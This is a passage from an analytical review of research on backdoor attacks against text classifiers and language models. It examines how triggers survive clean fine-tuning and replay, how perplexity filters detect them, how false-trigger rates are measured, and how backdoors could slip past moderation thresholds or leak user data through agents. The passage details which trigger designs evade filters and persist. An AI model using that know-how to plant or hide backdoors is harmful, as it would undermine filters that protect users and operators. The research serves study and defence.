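The protection is also uneven. At the higher learning rate, RIPPLES still flipped half or more of the negative reviews on BERT and over 80% of the offensive tweets. LWP flipped 56.5% of SST-2 texts at 1e-4, and Li and colleagues report that the model no longer fits the task properly above that rate. A spammer who can send many messages would settle for a success rate well below 50%. The defence works best against BadNet and RIPPLe, so an attacker who expects it has good reason to use another method.

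A study of a different kind of model shows how narrow the useful range can be. *When the World Lies* (2026) plants backdoors in world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond and that a controller can learn from. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned and a clean model on clean data at three learning rates, then measured a controller's score without and with the trigger:

| Learning rate | Poisoned model, no trigger → trigger | Clean model, no trigger → trigger |
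|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| 1e-3 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| 3e-3 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |

At a learning rate of 1e-3, the victim had already lost about a tenth or more of the score, but the backdoor still worked. At 3e-3 the trigger had no effect, but the same training ruined the clean model. With less data, a rate of 3e-3 ruined both the clean and backdoored models.

High learning rates may be more useful when the defender knows of a specific backdoor to train against. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one known backdoor from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights also weakened other backdoors that had not been targeted. This side effect was stronger at higher learning rates. But this was deliberate removal, and a victim who suspects nothing doesn't know of a backdoor to remove.

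For a victim who is fine-tuning anyway, using the highest learning rate that doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy is an easy precaution. In the prompt-safety experiment, full fine-tuning at four times the best rate lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while LoRA lost 3.4. But for full fine-tuning that higher rate was 2e-5, and most of the sentiment backdoors in BERT survived almost intact at that rate. The victim would need a rate well above 2e-5, and couldn't tell from clean accuracy whether the backdoor was gone.

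## Backdoors that fire by accident or are easily spotted

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal a surviving backdoor, but a filter on incoming text may detect the trigger and delete it before the classifier reads the text. Ordinary users may also set off the backdoor by writing something close enough to the trigger, and somebody may notice the strange results. An attack with either weakness is poor even if its flip rate is 100%, because the flip rate is measured only on texts that contain the exact trigger and reach the classifier unaltered.

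*Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed two metrics. The detection success rate (DSR) measures how often filters catch the trigger, and the false triggered rate (FTR) measures how often the backdoor fires by accident. The paper compared three kinds of trigger: a rare word such as "cf", an ordinary-looking sentence of the kind Dai and Chen used, and three common words that activate the backdoor only when all three appear.

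### The perplexity filter

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text T of m words,

PPL(T) = p(T)^(−1/m)

where p(T) is the probability that the model gives the whole text. A perplexity of 50 means that each word was, on average, about as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 words. A stray "cf" in a film review is hard to predict and disrupts the prediction of the next word, so deleting it usually lowers the perplexity.

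A filter called ONION looks for such words. In Yang and colleagues' simplified version, the filter deletes each word in turn, computes the perplexity of the remaining text and marks the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity. Then

DSR = (triggered texts in which the filter marks the trigger) / (all triggered texts)

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for a simple language model that predicts each word only from the one before it. After the deletion of a word w, the perplexity is at most

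C × [f(w) / p(neighbours)]^(1/(m−1)) × PPL(T)^(m/(m−1))

Here f(w) is the word's frequency in the model's training text, p(neighbours) is the probability that the words on either side appear together, and C is very close to 1. The bound is low when the word is rare and its neighbours form a common pair. The exponent 1/(m−1) weakens this effect in long texts. A bracketed ratio of one thousandth, for example, contributes a factor of 0.50 in an 11-word text but 0.97 in a 231-word text. The filter avoids this problem by ranking words within each text instead of applying one threshold to all texts.

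The filter found rare-word triggers in at least 98.3% of texts in the three sentiment datasets, but in only about 70% in the two toxicity datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that offensive texts already contain unusual words, which makes the trigger less likely to be among the 10% of words the filter marks. They didn't test this, but text length is unlikely to explain the difference. Jigsaw comments are only slightly shorter than Amazon reviews, averaging 64 to 70 words against 78 or 79, yet the filter found the trigger in 70.4% of Jigsaw texts and 99.5% of Amazon texts.

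The filter almost never found trigger sentences, with a DSR of at most 1.2%, but the counting rule made detection harder. Yang and colleagues counted a trigger sentence as detected only if the filter marked more than half of its words, because the backdoor still works when fewer are missing. An average tweet has 27 words including the ten-word trigger sentence, and the filter can mark only two or three of them, while a detection requires six. The DSR of 0.00% on Twitter therefore follows largely from the rule. The result for film reviews is more informative, since the filter could mark about 24 words and needed only eight, yet it caught 0.04% of the trigger sentences.

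DSR also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost through filtering, which marks 10% of the words in clean texts too. Cui, Yuan and colleagues measured this loss in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) with OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that reproduces twelve attacks and five defences. On SST-2, ONION cut the flip rate of an inserted-word backdoor from 100% to 20.5%, but cut the flip rate of a sentence backdoor only to 95.5%. It also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy from 91.1% to 86.8%. These backdoors came from poisoned training data and had not been through clean fine-tuning, but that matters little for the filter, which uses only the text. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Twitter, the DSR for rare words was 69.60% both for a model poisoned directly and for one that had gone through clean fine-tuning.

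### False triggers

Yang and colleagues first define the FTR of a piece of text, S, that is not the true trigger. It is the attack success rate on non-target texts that contain S. They then measure something slightly different, by inserting S into every non-target test text:

FTR(S) = (non-target texts assigned to the target class after S is inserted) / (all non-target texts)

Inserting a phrase into test texts avoids two problems with using only texts that already contain it. A test set may contain very few such texts, even if people often use the phrase, so a rate based on them would be inaccurate. Different phrases also occur in different texts, so comparing phrases would partly mean comparing texts. Insertion isolates the phrase's effect, but the phrase may not fit the surrounding text as it would if the reviewer had written it.

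The FTR of a whole trigger is the average FTR of the fragments of it that people might plausibly write. Yang and colleagues approximate this average with five fragments per trigger.

Their main example is a BERT classifier for IMDb film reviews, measured before any clean fine-tuning. The trigger is the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". These are the percentages of non-target reviews that end up in the target class:

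| Inserted text | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Full trigger sentence | 6.21 | 95.97 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90 | 94.41 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70 | 92.65 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77 | 39.59 |

Two of the fragments trigger the backdoor almost as well as the full sentence, and a reviewer could easily write either one. The clean model's output barely changes with any of the four, so the backdoor causes nearly all of the effect.

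To find out why, Yang and colleagues looked at the model's attention scores, which indicate how much weight the model gives each word. In the poisoned model, these scores concentrated on the trigger sentence, and a fragment of it still received a large share. The researchers suggest that the backdoor fires once enough trigger words are present. This fits the results, but they did not change the scores to see whether the predictions would stop flipping.

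### Training on partial triggers

The poisoned training data paired the full trigger sentence with the target label but did not systematically include fragments of it with correct labels. As a result, there was little in the data to train the model to respond only to the whole sentence.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, SOS, supplies such examples. For IMDb the trigger words are "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". Some training texts contain all three words and carry the target label. Others contain only two and keep their correct label. This second group must include texts from both classes, because if partial triggers appeared only in negative reviews, the model could learn that two trigger words mean "negative", which would be a new backdoor. During this training, SOS changes only the embeddings of the trigger words.

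At test time, the attacker inserts a natural sentence that contains all three words. Four differently worded sentences each flipped between 95.6% and 95.8% of the reviews, so the attacker needn't repeat one suspicious sentence. The average FTR on IMDb was 63.85% for the sentence attack and 8.35% for SOS. On the three fragments in the table above, SOS averages 8.1% and the clean model 6.5%, so most of the remaining false triggers are ordinary classification errors.

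SOS differs from the sentence attack by adding partial-trigger examples and changing only embeddings, and Yang and colleagues did not test these differences separately. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that partial-trigger examples reduce accidental firing. Its attack puts one trigger word in a prompt's instruction and another in the text the instruction refers to. When the training data had as many examples of each partial kind as fully triggered ones, the instruction word alone set off the backdoor in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, 3.44% of the time. With half as many partial examples, the rate was 35.11%.

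### False triggers after clean fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues then acted as the victim and fine-tuned some of the poisoned models on a different clean dataset for the same task. They used the same learning rate and batch size as the default tests of 2020. The "before" figures come from the attacker's dataset and the "after" figures from the victim's. All are percentages:

| Attacker's data → victim's data | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | FTR before | FTR after |
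|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → IMDb | Rare word | 99.98 | 95.65 | – | – |
| Amazon → IMDb | Sentence | 99.50 | 96.06 | 55.23 | 48.62 |
| Amazon → IMDb | Three words (SOS) | 99.98 | 94.23 | 4.11 | 8.01 |
| Yelp → IMDb | Rare word | 98.56 | 96.15 | – | – |
| Yelp → IMDb | Sentence | 98.54 | 96.01 | 72.02 | 71.67 |
| Yelp → IMDb | Three words (SOS) | 97.18 | 40.21 | 5.50 | 9.16 |
| Jigsaw → Twitter | Rare word | 98.84 | 34.39 | – | – |
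| Jigsaw → Twitter | Sentence | 99.49 | 99.97 | 99.23 | 88.09 |
| Jigsaw → Twitter | Three words (SOS) | 98.50 | 99.94 | 10.27 | 8.90 |

Clean fine-tuning did not make the sentence backdoors more selective. The FTR for Jigsaw was 11 points lower after fine-tuning, but the two figures come from different texts, and the later one was measured on tweets. On those same tweets, a model poisoned directly on Twitter, with no later fine-tuning, had almost the same FTR (88.00%, compared with 88.09%).

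#### Trigger fragments inside offensive words

The rare-word backdoor survived on film reviews but mostly failed on tweets. Yang and colleagues explain that some offensive words contain the trigger as a fragment. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so a piece identical to "cf" or "bb" could appear in clean tweets. Fine-tuning would then change the trigger's embedding and weaken the backdoor. If those tweets are labeled "offensive", the change would push the trigger away from the attacker's target class.

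They present this as an explanation but report no test of it. BERT's vocabulary also limits which words could affect the embedding of the trigger "bb", because it has separate entries for pieces that begin a word and pieces that continue one. Only words that BERT splits right after an initial "bb" would affect it, not words with "bb" in the middle or at the end.

Counting those pieces in the tweets would be a simple check. Separate results for the five models would also help, since the 34.39% is an average and each model has a different trigger word. If the explanation is right, the trigger words that occur most often as pieces should have lost the most.

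Longer training could also explain some of the loss. Three passes through 70,000 tweets take about 6,600 updates, compared with about 2,200 for the 23,000 IMDb reviews. In the 2020 tests, the BadNet backdoor planted with Jigsaw data mostly survived on tweets with many offensive words, but the victim model was trained for far fewer updates and each test tweet contained three triggers.

Fine-tuning on data that contains a trigger's words doesn't always erase the backdoor. The trigger sentence for toxicity is "Here are my thoughts and my comments for this thing", and SOS used "thoughts", "comments" and "thing". These words are far more common in tweets than "cf", yet both backdoors survived almost completely.

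#### The loss from Yelp to IMDb

SOS kept only 40.21% when the attacker used Yelp reviews. Yang and colleagues point out that Amazon has many more film reviews than Yelp, so the subject changes less when the backdoor is planted with Amazon data. They also suggest that a model memorises a fixed sentence more easily than several independent words.

The OpenBackdoor results show that similar subject matter isn't enough. Cui, Yuan and colleagues planted SOS using SST-2 and fine-tuned the model on IMDb, both of which consist of film reviews. The attack's success rate was 10.54%, compared with 93.09% when they swapped the datasets. They attribute the difference to the size of the victim's dataset, but IMDb reviews are also twelve times as long on average, and a longer text dilutes the trigger. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

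### What the false triggered rate leaves out

The FTR depends heavily on the choice of fragments. For the IMDb sentence attack, the five rates were 94.41%, 92.65%, 39.59%, 12.31% and 80.31%, so the reported average of 63.85% isn't close to any of them. The two fragments that mention a nearby cinema average 26%, while the other three average 89%.

Yang and colleagues found that the average was 75.55% with three fragments, 63.85% with five, 66.01% with seven and 64.43% with nine, and concluded that five are enough. Adding more fragments of the same kind beyond five changed the average little, but another tester might start with a different kind. The definition also leaves room for judgement about what counts as a fragment. For example, two of the five IMDb texts begin "My friends have watched", which rearranges the words of the trigger.

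The Amazon results suggest that one phrase can largely determine whether the backdoor fires. Both fragments containing "last weekend" triggered it at least 99.5% of the time, while the three without it had rates from 6.77% to 45.21%. Reporting the rate for each fragment would show what the backdoor responds to, which an average hides.

Yang and colleagues report no FTR for rare-word triggers because a single word has no shorter sequence of words to test, so the blank cells in the table mean the rate wasn't measured, not that it was zero. Ordinary users can still write the exact trigger by accident, and FTR doesn't count those cases because it excludes the true trigger. The version of BERT they used lowercases all text, so "MB" for megabytes becomes the trigger "mb", and "MN" for Minnesota becomes "mn". A product review that mentions a file size could therefore activate the backdoor at close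 to the full ASR.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, considers it plausible that training a model on one trigger also lets close variants activate the backdoor. He tests a method for recovering triggers from a model's weights. Some of his models also learned to behave honestly after decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording, much like the partial triggers in SOS.

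### False activations per million messages

An FTR doesn't include how often people write the fragment. Let r be the share of all messages that contain the fragment and belong outside the target class. The expected number of extra errors per million messages is then

1,000,000 × r × (FTR of the fragment − clean model's flip rate for it)

Suppose one film review in 1,000 contains "I have watched this movie with my friends" and half of those reviews belong outside the target class. Then r is 0.0005, or 500 reviews per million. A clean model would misclassify about 35 of them (6.90%), the model with the sentence backdoor 472 (94.41%) and the SOS model 53 (10.60%). The sentence backdoor would cause about 440 extra errors per million reviews, and SOS about 20.

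Even 440 errors would lower overall accuracy by only 0.04 points, far too little to notice in an ordinary test. Someone would have to look at individual results to find them. Yang and colleagues expect users to notice when their own reviews get the wrong label, but many users never see the label. In toxicity detection, the error lets an insulting tweet through, and its author has no reason to complain.

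The number of extra errors is proportional to the assumed frequency of the phrase. If only one review in 100,000 contained it, the sentence backdoor would cause four or five extra errors. A fragment with a lower FTR can also cause more errors than one with a higher FTR if it is common enough. If the "nearby cinema" fragment (FTR 39.59%) were ten times as common as the "with my friends" fragment, it would cause almost four times as many extra errors. The published average gives both fragments the same weight.

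Real word counts vary widely, even between similar sources. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted words in three collections of chatbot conversations. These are the numbers of English conversation rounds that contain each word, per million:

| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| petrichor | 79 | 0 | 42 |
| dormant | 569 | 201 | 1,929 |
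| python | 9,629 | 14,224 | 39,435 |
| explain | 56,717 | 54,984 | 52,700 |

"Dormant" is almost ten times as common in WildChat as in ChatAlpaca, so an estimate for one service may be far off for another. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives frequencies for three ordinary words used as triggers. Among clean coding instructions, 0.1% contain "please", 15% contain "function" and 23% contain "given". If a backdoor fired every time its trigger appeared, a million of these instructions would activate it about 1,000 times if the trigger were "please" and 230,000 times if it were "given". Yang and colleagues' FTR would count none of these activations, because each instruction contains the true trigger.

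### Stealth and preserved meaning in OpenBackdoor

Cui, Yuan and colleagues consider FTR meaningful for triggers made of several words, such as sentences or word combinations, but they don't report it for the attacks they test. They say DSR only works for triggers made of individual words or word pieces. They propose measuring stealth by how much the trigger raises a text's average perplexity and how many grammatical errors it adds.

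Cui, Yuan and colleagues also measure what they call validity, meaning whether a triggered text still means the same as the original. They compare the two versions directly, using a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to score their similarity. ASRD picks up changes of meaning only indirectly, through a clean model's predictions.

These are some of their results on sentiment data:

| Attack | Change in perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity (%) |
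|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES (rare word) | +351.41 | 0.71 | 93.21 |
| LWP (two rare words) | +702.95 | 1.44 | 89.29 |
| SOS (three common words) | −25.27 | 0.85 | 71.90 |
| TrojanLM (generated sentence) | +5.02 | −2.05 | 7.10 |

RIPPLES preserves the text's meaning, though it is conspicuous. SOS slightly lowers the text's perplexity, but that doesn't guarantee that the text looks natural. In one example, the SOS sentence about a shopping trip interrupts the phrase "a future ravaged by dragons", which a human reader would notice at once.

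The similarity score matters most for TrojanLM, which inserts sentences written by a language model. Its backdoor was planted on SST-2 and still had a 92.72% success rate after fine-tuning on clean IMDb data, the highest of the six attacks compared in that test. But its similarity score was only 7.10%, so some predictions may have flipped because the inserted sentences changed the text's meaning, not because the backdoor survived.

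Similarity scores also don't reliably show whether an edit has changed a review's sentiment. Adding a neutral twelve-word sentence to a short review lowers the score without changing the reviewer's opinion, while deleting "not" may reverse the opinion and barely lower the score. For a sentiment test, people would have to check whether the correct label is still the same.

### Different measurements under one name

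Later researchers use "false triggered rate" and similar names for several quantities. Huang and colleagues stay close to the original meaning and measure how often the target output appears when a prompt contains only some of the trigger words, or contains them in the wrong place. They report seven rates, one for each kind of incomplete or misplaced trigger.

When the share of poisoned examples for GPT-J rose from 1% to 3%, the false triggered rate for the instruction word alone fell from 32.94% to 3.44%, and the attack's success rate rose from 81.50% to 96.17%. The number of partial-trigger examples also grew, which probably explains the lower false triggered rate. For LLaMA-7B with 3% poisoning, the seven false triggered rates ranged from 0.87% to 2.06%, compared with 2.17% to 2.97% for an unpoisoned model, so incomplete triggers caused no measurable increase over ordinary errors.

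Other researchers measure how often the target behaviour appears on clean inputs, with no fragment inserted. Zhan and colleagues and *Kerkoporta* (2026) both do this for coding agents. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which covers models that describe code in words, reports rates below 0.1% in most cases and a maximum of 1.2%. The highest rates came from triggers that vary from text to text, and the researchers suspect these match clean inputs by accident more often.

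Unlike Yang and colleagues' FTR, a clean-input rate reflects how common accidental triggers are in the test data. But in a small sample, it can be near zero just because none of the text resembles the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, distinguishes "robust inputs", on which slight variations of the trigger still work, from "side-effect inputs", which contain no trigger but on which the backdoor changes the output.

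*AGENTQ* (2026), which studies agents that call software tools, shows why both are needed. The backdoored models never called the attacker's tool on inputs without the trigger. But in one model, the attack still succeeded 81% to 90% of the time after changes to the trigger's capitalisation, punctuation or position, or paraphrasing of its key words, compared with 90% for the original trigger. This backdoor is perfectly selective when measured on clean inputs, but a user who wrote something similar to the trigger would probably set it off.

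A low false-trigger rate (FTR) may also mean that the backdoor hardly works. *TrojanWorld* (2026) makes this point about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and recommends reading the FTR together with the attack's success rate. The same caution applies to SOS after fine-tuning from Yelp to IMDb, where the FTR was low, at 9.16%, but the full trigger worked only 40.21% of the time.

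*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) measures how often backdoors fire by accident on ordinary queries. The paper's backdoored agents leak stored user information when a query contains certain specialist words, such as the name of a dementia drug. On 5,000 general-purpose queries without an intended trigger, backdoors triggered by one word fired 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the model, and those triggered by a five-word combination fired 0.1% of the time.

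Even the lower rate would mean about 1,000 false activations per million queries. That estimate rests on only five activations in 5,000 queries, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 400 to 2,300 per million. The test queries were also general, whereas the attack targets specialised assistants, such as one for people who care for dementia patients. Those users would mention the drug routinely, so the backdoor would activate far more often for them than it did in this test.

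## Several rounds of fine-tuning and the practice of real deployments

The tests described so far measure the backdoor right after a poisoned model's first round of fine-tuning. Many users train a model more than once, to adapt it to a second task or update it with new data. Cui and colleagues trained poisoned models on clean data twice, the second time mostly on unrelated tasks.

### Sentiment, then mathematics and code

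The backdoored models were small versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA3.2, with 1 billion. For the attacks that train on poisoned data, 40% of the SST-2 training texts contained the trigger. The victim then trained the models on clean SST-2 texts for three passes. This is a hard case for the attacker because the clean data come from the same task that the backdoor targets.

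In the second round, the victim trained on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of programming exercises. For the two larger models, Cui and colleagues mixed in 2,000 clean SST-2 texts, which made up about 27% of the round's data. Developers use this technique, called data replay, to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task.

They compared four attacks. BadNet's trigger was an arbitrary string of rare tokens. BadNet-CE used tokens chosen to make the poisoned examples easy to learn. BadEdit changed the weights directly, without training on poisoned data. P-Trojan, their own attack, used a trigger chosen to align the gradients of the backdoor and the clean sentiment task. These are the attack success rates (ASR) in percent:

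| Model | Attack | At release | After clean SST-2 | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

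BadNet disappeared from the Qwen model in the first round, but it had worked on fewer than half the texts to begin with. Its drop from 87% to 4% in LLaMA is better evidence that clean training can erase a simple backdoor. BadNet-CE and P-Trojan both started at 100% in both models, but BadNet-CE fell to 17% and 29% while P-Trojan stayed at 100%, so a perfect score at release is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will survive.

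Every success rate in the paper is a whole percentage, which suggests that Cui and colleagues tested on 100 texts. If so, a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 97%. BadNet-CE's rise from 4% to 17% in the Qwen model is too large to be sampling error. The first round of fine-tuning seemed to have removed the backdoor, but it partly returned after the second, which also contained no triggers. This happened in one model and may not be typical, since the same attack kept fading in LLaMA.

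Cui and colleagues compare three models that differ in trigger length as well as size, so their results can't show an effect of size. The trigger had 3 tokens in the smallest model, 10 in the largest and 15 in LLaMA. Cui and colleagues nevertheless conclude that optimised triggers matter more as models grow, because BadNet reached 100% at release in the smallest model and only 46% in the largest.

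P-Trojan also survived some other sequences. The Qwen model's ASR was 99% after training on mathematics and code, and 98% after subsequent training on clean SST-2. ASR stayed at 100% after training on SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment instead of two. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes earlier work in which backdoors survived further fine-tuning on other datasets.

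The attack was sometimes noticeable, though. After both rounds, the Qwen model with P-Trojan scored 87.8% on clean SST-2 and 41.0% on GSM8K, compared with 93.6% and 58.9% for an unpoisoned model with the same training. A victim with a clean model for comparison would notice the 18-point gap in mathematics. LLaMA had no such loss.

### A refusal instead of the wrong label

The attacker's target output in these tests is the sentence "sorry, I cannot answer that" rather than the opposite sentiment, so the success rates are not comparable with the flip rates in the BERT tests. An unpoisoned model would almost never answer a film review with that refusal, so the baseline here should be close to zero, whereas unpoisoned BERT had flip rates of 4% to 9% on SST-2.

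Clean training may also remove a backdoor more easily when its output is a refusal rather than a label. If the attacker wants the answer "positive", that answer is correct for about half the clean reviews, so the victim's training still teaches the model to give it. A refusal is never correct, so every clean example makes it less likely. This could partly explain why BadNet nearly vanished from LLaMA but mostly survived in BERT at the default settings, although the models, triggers and training data also differ. Running the same attacks with a label as the output would show how much the refusal matters.

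The effect of a refusal on a spam filter is also unclear. Software written to handle only "spam" or "not spam" might deliver the message, block it or report an error, and the spammer benefits only if the message is delivered.

### Why keeping the old task can keep the backdoor

To find out what replay contributed, Cui and colleagues repeated the second round on Qwen2.5-1.5B without the SST-2 texts. They also tried FREEZE, which holds some of the weights fixed. All three runs started from the P-Trojan model after its first clean round, when its ASR was 100% and its SST-2 accuracy 94.3%. These are the results in percent:

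| Second round | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67 | 80.83 | 46.00 | 45.80 |
| All weights, with replay | 100 | 87.79 | 41.00 | 46.20 |
| FREEZE | 100 | 94.95 | 58.23 | 9.80 |

Without replay, the backdoor weakened along with performance on the sentiment task. This is probably because both depend on some of the same weights, and training on mathematics and code changes those weights without preserving either.

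Training on replayed reviews moves the weights back toward good sentiment classification, and the same updates can repair the backdoor because P-Trojan aligns its gradients with those of the classification task. Freezing weights preserves both behaviours more directly, since the frozen weights keep whatever they contributed to each. However, freezing also left the model almost unable to learn programming, so a victim who wanted a coding model would not accept it.

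Cui and colleagues argue from this that methods for preserving knowledge also preserve backdoors. Results for the other attacks limit that claim. After a second round with the same replay, BadNet ended at 0% in Qwen and 2% in LLaMA. Clean reviews had removed BadNet's backdoor in the first place, so adding more of them was unlikely to restore it. Replay seems to help only a backdoor that the attacker has tied to the replayed task.

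The comparison without replay also covers only one attack on one model. The smallest model may be a second case. According to the appendix, it was fine-tuned without replay, although a table caption implies that all three models used it. After the second round, its SST-2 accuracy was still 90.9% and P-Trojan's ASR was 99%. If the appendix is right, the backdoor can survive without replay, as long as the model retains the original task in some other way.

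### The persistence ratio

Cui and colleagues summarise survival in one number:

Persistence ratio = ASR after the victim's fine-tuning / ASR at release

The ratio of a backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning to its rate before separates how well the backdoor lasts from how well the attacker planted it. This is useful when attacks start with different success rates, but the ratio alone can rank attacks in the wrong order. BadEdit's success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 53% to 52% over the two rounds, a ratio of 98%. BadNet's success rate in the smallest model fell from 100% to 70% in the first round, a ratio of 70%, but BadNet still worked more often than BadEdit.

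The ratio is imprecise when the starting rate is low. With 100 texts per measurement, sampling error alone could put BadEdit's 98% anywhere from about 75% to 128%, if the two measurements are treated as independent. Cui and colleagues also appear to cap the ratio at 100%. BadEdit's rate in LLaMA rose from 49% to 55%, a ratio of 112%, but their table lists 100%. The cap hides this six-point rise, which has no obvious cause and hints at how much these figures vary by chance.

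A more serious problem is that the formula ignores how a clean model would score, and BadEdit may not have left a working backdoor. Cui and colleagues say that the target output was a refusal for the three attacks that use poisoned data, but that BadEdit followed its original setup. If its target was a sentiment label and the test texts came from both classes, a clean model would score about 50%. BadEdit's rates in the two larger models are all between 49% and 55%.

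On the smallest model, BadEdit's ASR was 69% at release, when the model classified only 70% of clean reviews correctly. Clean training raised the accuracy to 90% and lowered the ASR to 48%, as expected if BadEdit had damaged the classifier and the victim's training repaired it.

Subtracting the clean model's rate from both measurements would correct for this:

Corrected ratio = (ASR after fine-tuning − clean ASR) / (ASR at release − clean ASR)

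With a clean rate of 50%, BadEdit's 98% in Qwen2.5-1.5B becomes 2/3, or 67%. One text more or less would then change the result by about 33 points, so the data can't support any conclusion about persistence. Reporting the raw success rates alongside the clean model's avoids this problem.

### Rare violations and decision thresholds

The filters that companies run differ from the test classifiers in several ways that affect how useful a surviving backdoor is. One is class balance. Offensive tweets and spam are common in the OffensEval and Enron data, but on Facebook the prevalence of violent and graphic content was 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of adult nudity was 0.07% to 0.08%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures describe what remains on the platform after enforcement, so the share among new posts is probably higher.

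Class balance doesn't affect the flip rate itself, but when violations are rare, the operator has to build a different classifier. The 2019 network trained on the OffensEval tweets missed 37% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. If 0.2% of a million posts were violations, a filter with these error rates would catch 1,260 violations and flag about 70,000 harmless posts, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Meta reports that its enforcement as a whole has a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. To match the Facebook figure while catching the same 1,260 violations, the filter could flag only about 125 harmless posts.

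Raising the decision threshold, the score a text must reach before the system acts, can reduce false flags. The classifier tests take the more probable label, so for two classes the threshold is 50%. Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems to remove less content by mistake, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports recalibrating the thresholds of classifiers that guard a chatbot, as one step in making them practical.

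For a threshold t, the flip rate becomes

LFR(t) = (triggered harmful texts with a harm score below t) / (all triggered harmful texts)

A higher threshold can only raise this number. Suppose an abusive post scores 97% without the trigger and 80% with it. At a threshold of 50% the attack fails, but at 90% the post stays up. A backdoor that clean training has mostly removed could therefore still help an attacker get past a filter that removes only the clearest cases. The clean model's flip rate also rises with the threshold, so a tester needs to measure both rates at the threshold the operator would use.

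Triggered inputs are rare, which also limits detectors that look for them. On their poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Cui and colleagues tried a detector called BadActs, which examines a model's internal activity. It recognised 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. If one message in 100,000 contained a trigger, the operator would get about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

### Several filters in a row

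A test measures one classifier, but a platform's decision usually depends on more than one. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes models that predict whether content breaks a rule. A separate system then decides whether to delete the content, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers. Since then Meta has added language models and, for some removals, several layers of review.

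Whether a second filter protects against a backdoor depends on how the operator combines the two. Suppose a poisoned filter has a flip rate of 80% and an independent clean filter misses 5% of the same texts. If either filter can block a message, 4% of the triggered texts get through (0.8 × 0.05). If both must agree to block it, 81% get through (1 − 0.2 × 0.95). Requiring agreement reduces mistakes on harmless content, but it lets an attacker succeed by fooling just one filter. The two filters might also miss the same triggered texts if the operator fine-tuned both from the same poisoned weights.

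In some areas, including biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select relevant content, which a slower reasoning model then reviews (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A backdoor in a small classifier could keep a text from reaching the reasoning model. However, OpenAI sets these classifiers to miss as little relevant content as possible, so a trigger would have to push the score very low.

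Spam filters use evidence beyond the text. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes two of Gmail's defences, a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware, and a second model that evaluates hundreds of signals once the system has flagged a risky message. A trigger word can change how a text classifier labels an email, but it doesn't change the other signals. The Enron tests measure only the text classifier, so a flip rate of 58% doesn't mean that 58% of spam would reach an inbox.

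Meta reported in 2025 that it was using language models to take posts out of the human review queue when the models were highly confident that a post broke no rule. A backdoor with "harmless" as its target class could produce that kind of confident answer, and no reviewer would then see the post. Meta has not reported any such case.

### Retraining on new data

Operators keep changing their filters because spammers change their messages and platforms change their rules. OpenAI notes that a new policy requires retraining a conventional classifier. In 2022, Meta described its models as learning from reviewers' decisions. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it promises to monitor continuously and refine models quickly when problems appear.

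How repeated fine-tuning affects a backdoor depends on which weights each update starts from. If the operator continues from the current weights, every update adds another round of clean training, as in the experiments of Cui and colleagues. If the operator returns to the original downloaded model each time, every update starts with the backdoor at full strength, so the single-round test is the better guide. Meta, Google and OpenAI don't say in these accounts which they do.

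Retraining may also break the survival tests' shared assumption that the victim's data never contain the trigger. Once triggered spam reaches people, some of them report it, and the operator may add those messages to the training data with the correct label. The next update would then train directly against the backdoor. None of the tests measures how using a backdoor affects its survival. An attacker who sends a million triggered emails might lose the backdoor within a few updates, while one who sends ten might keep it for years.

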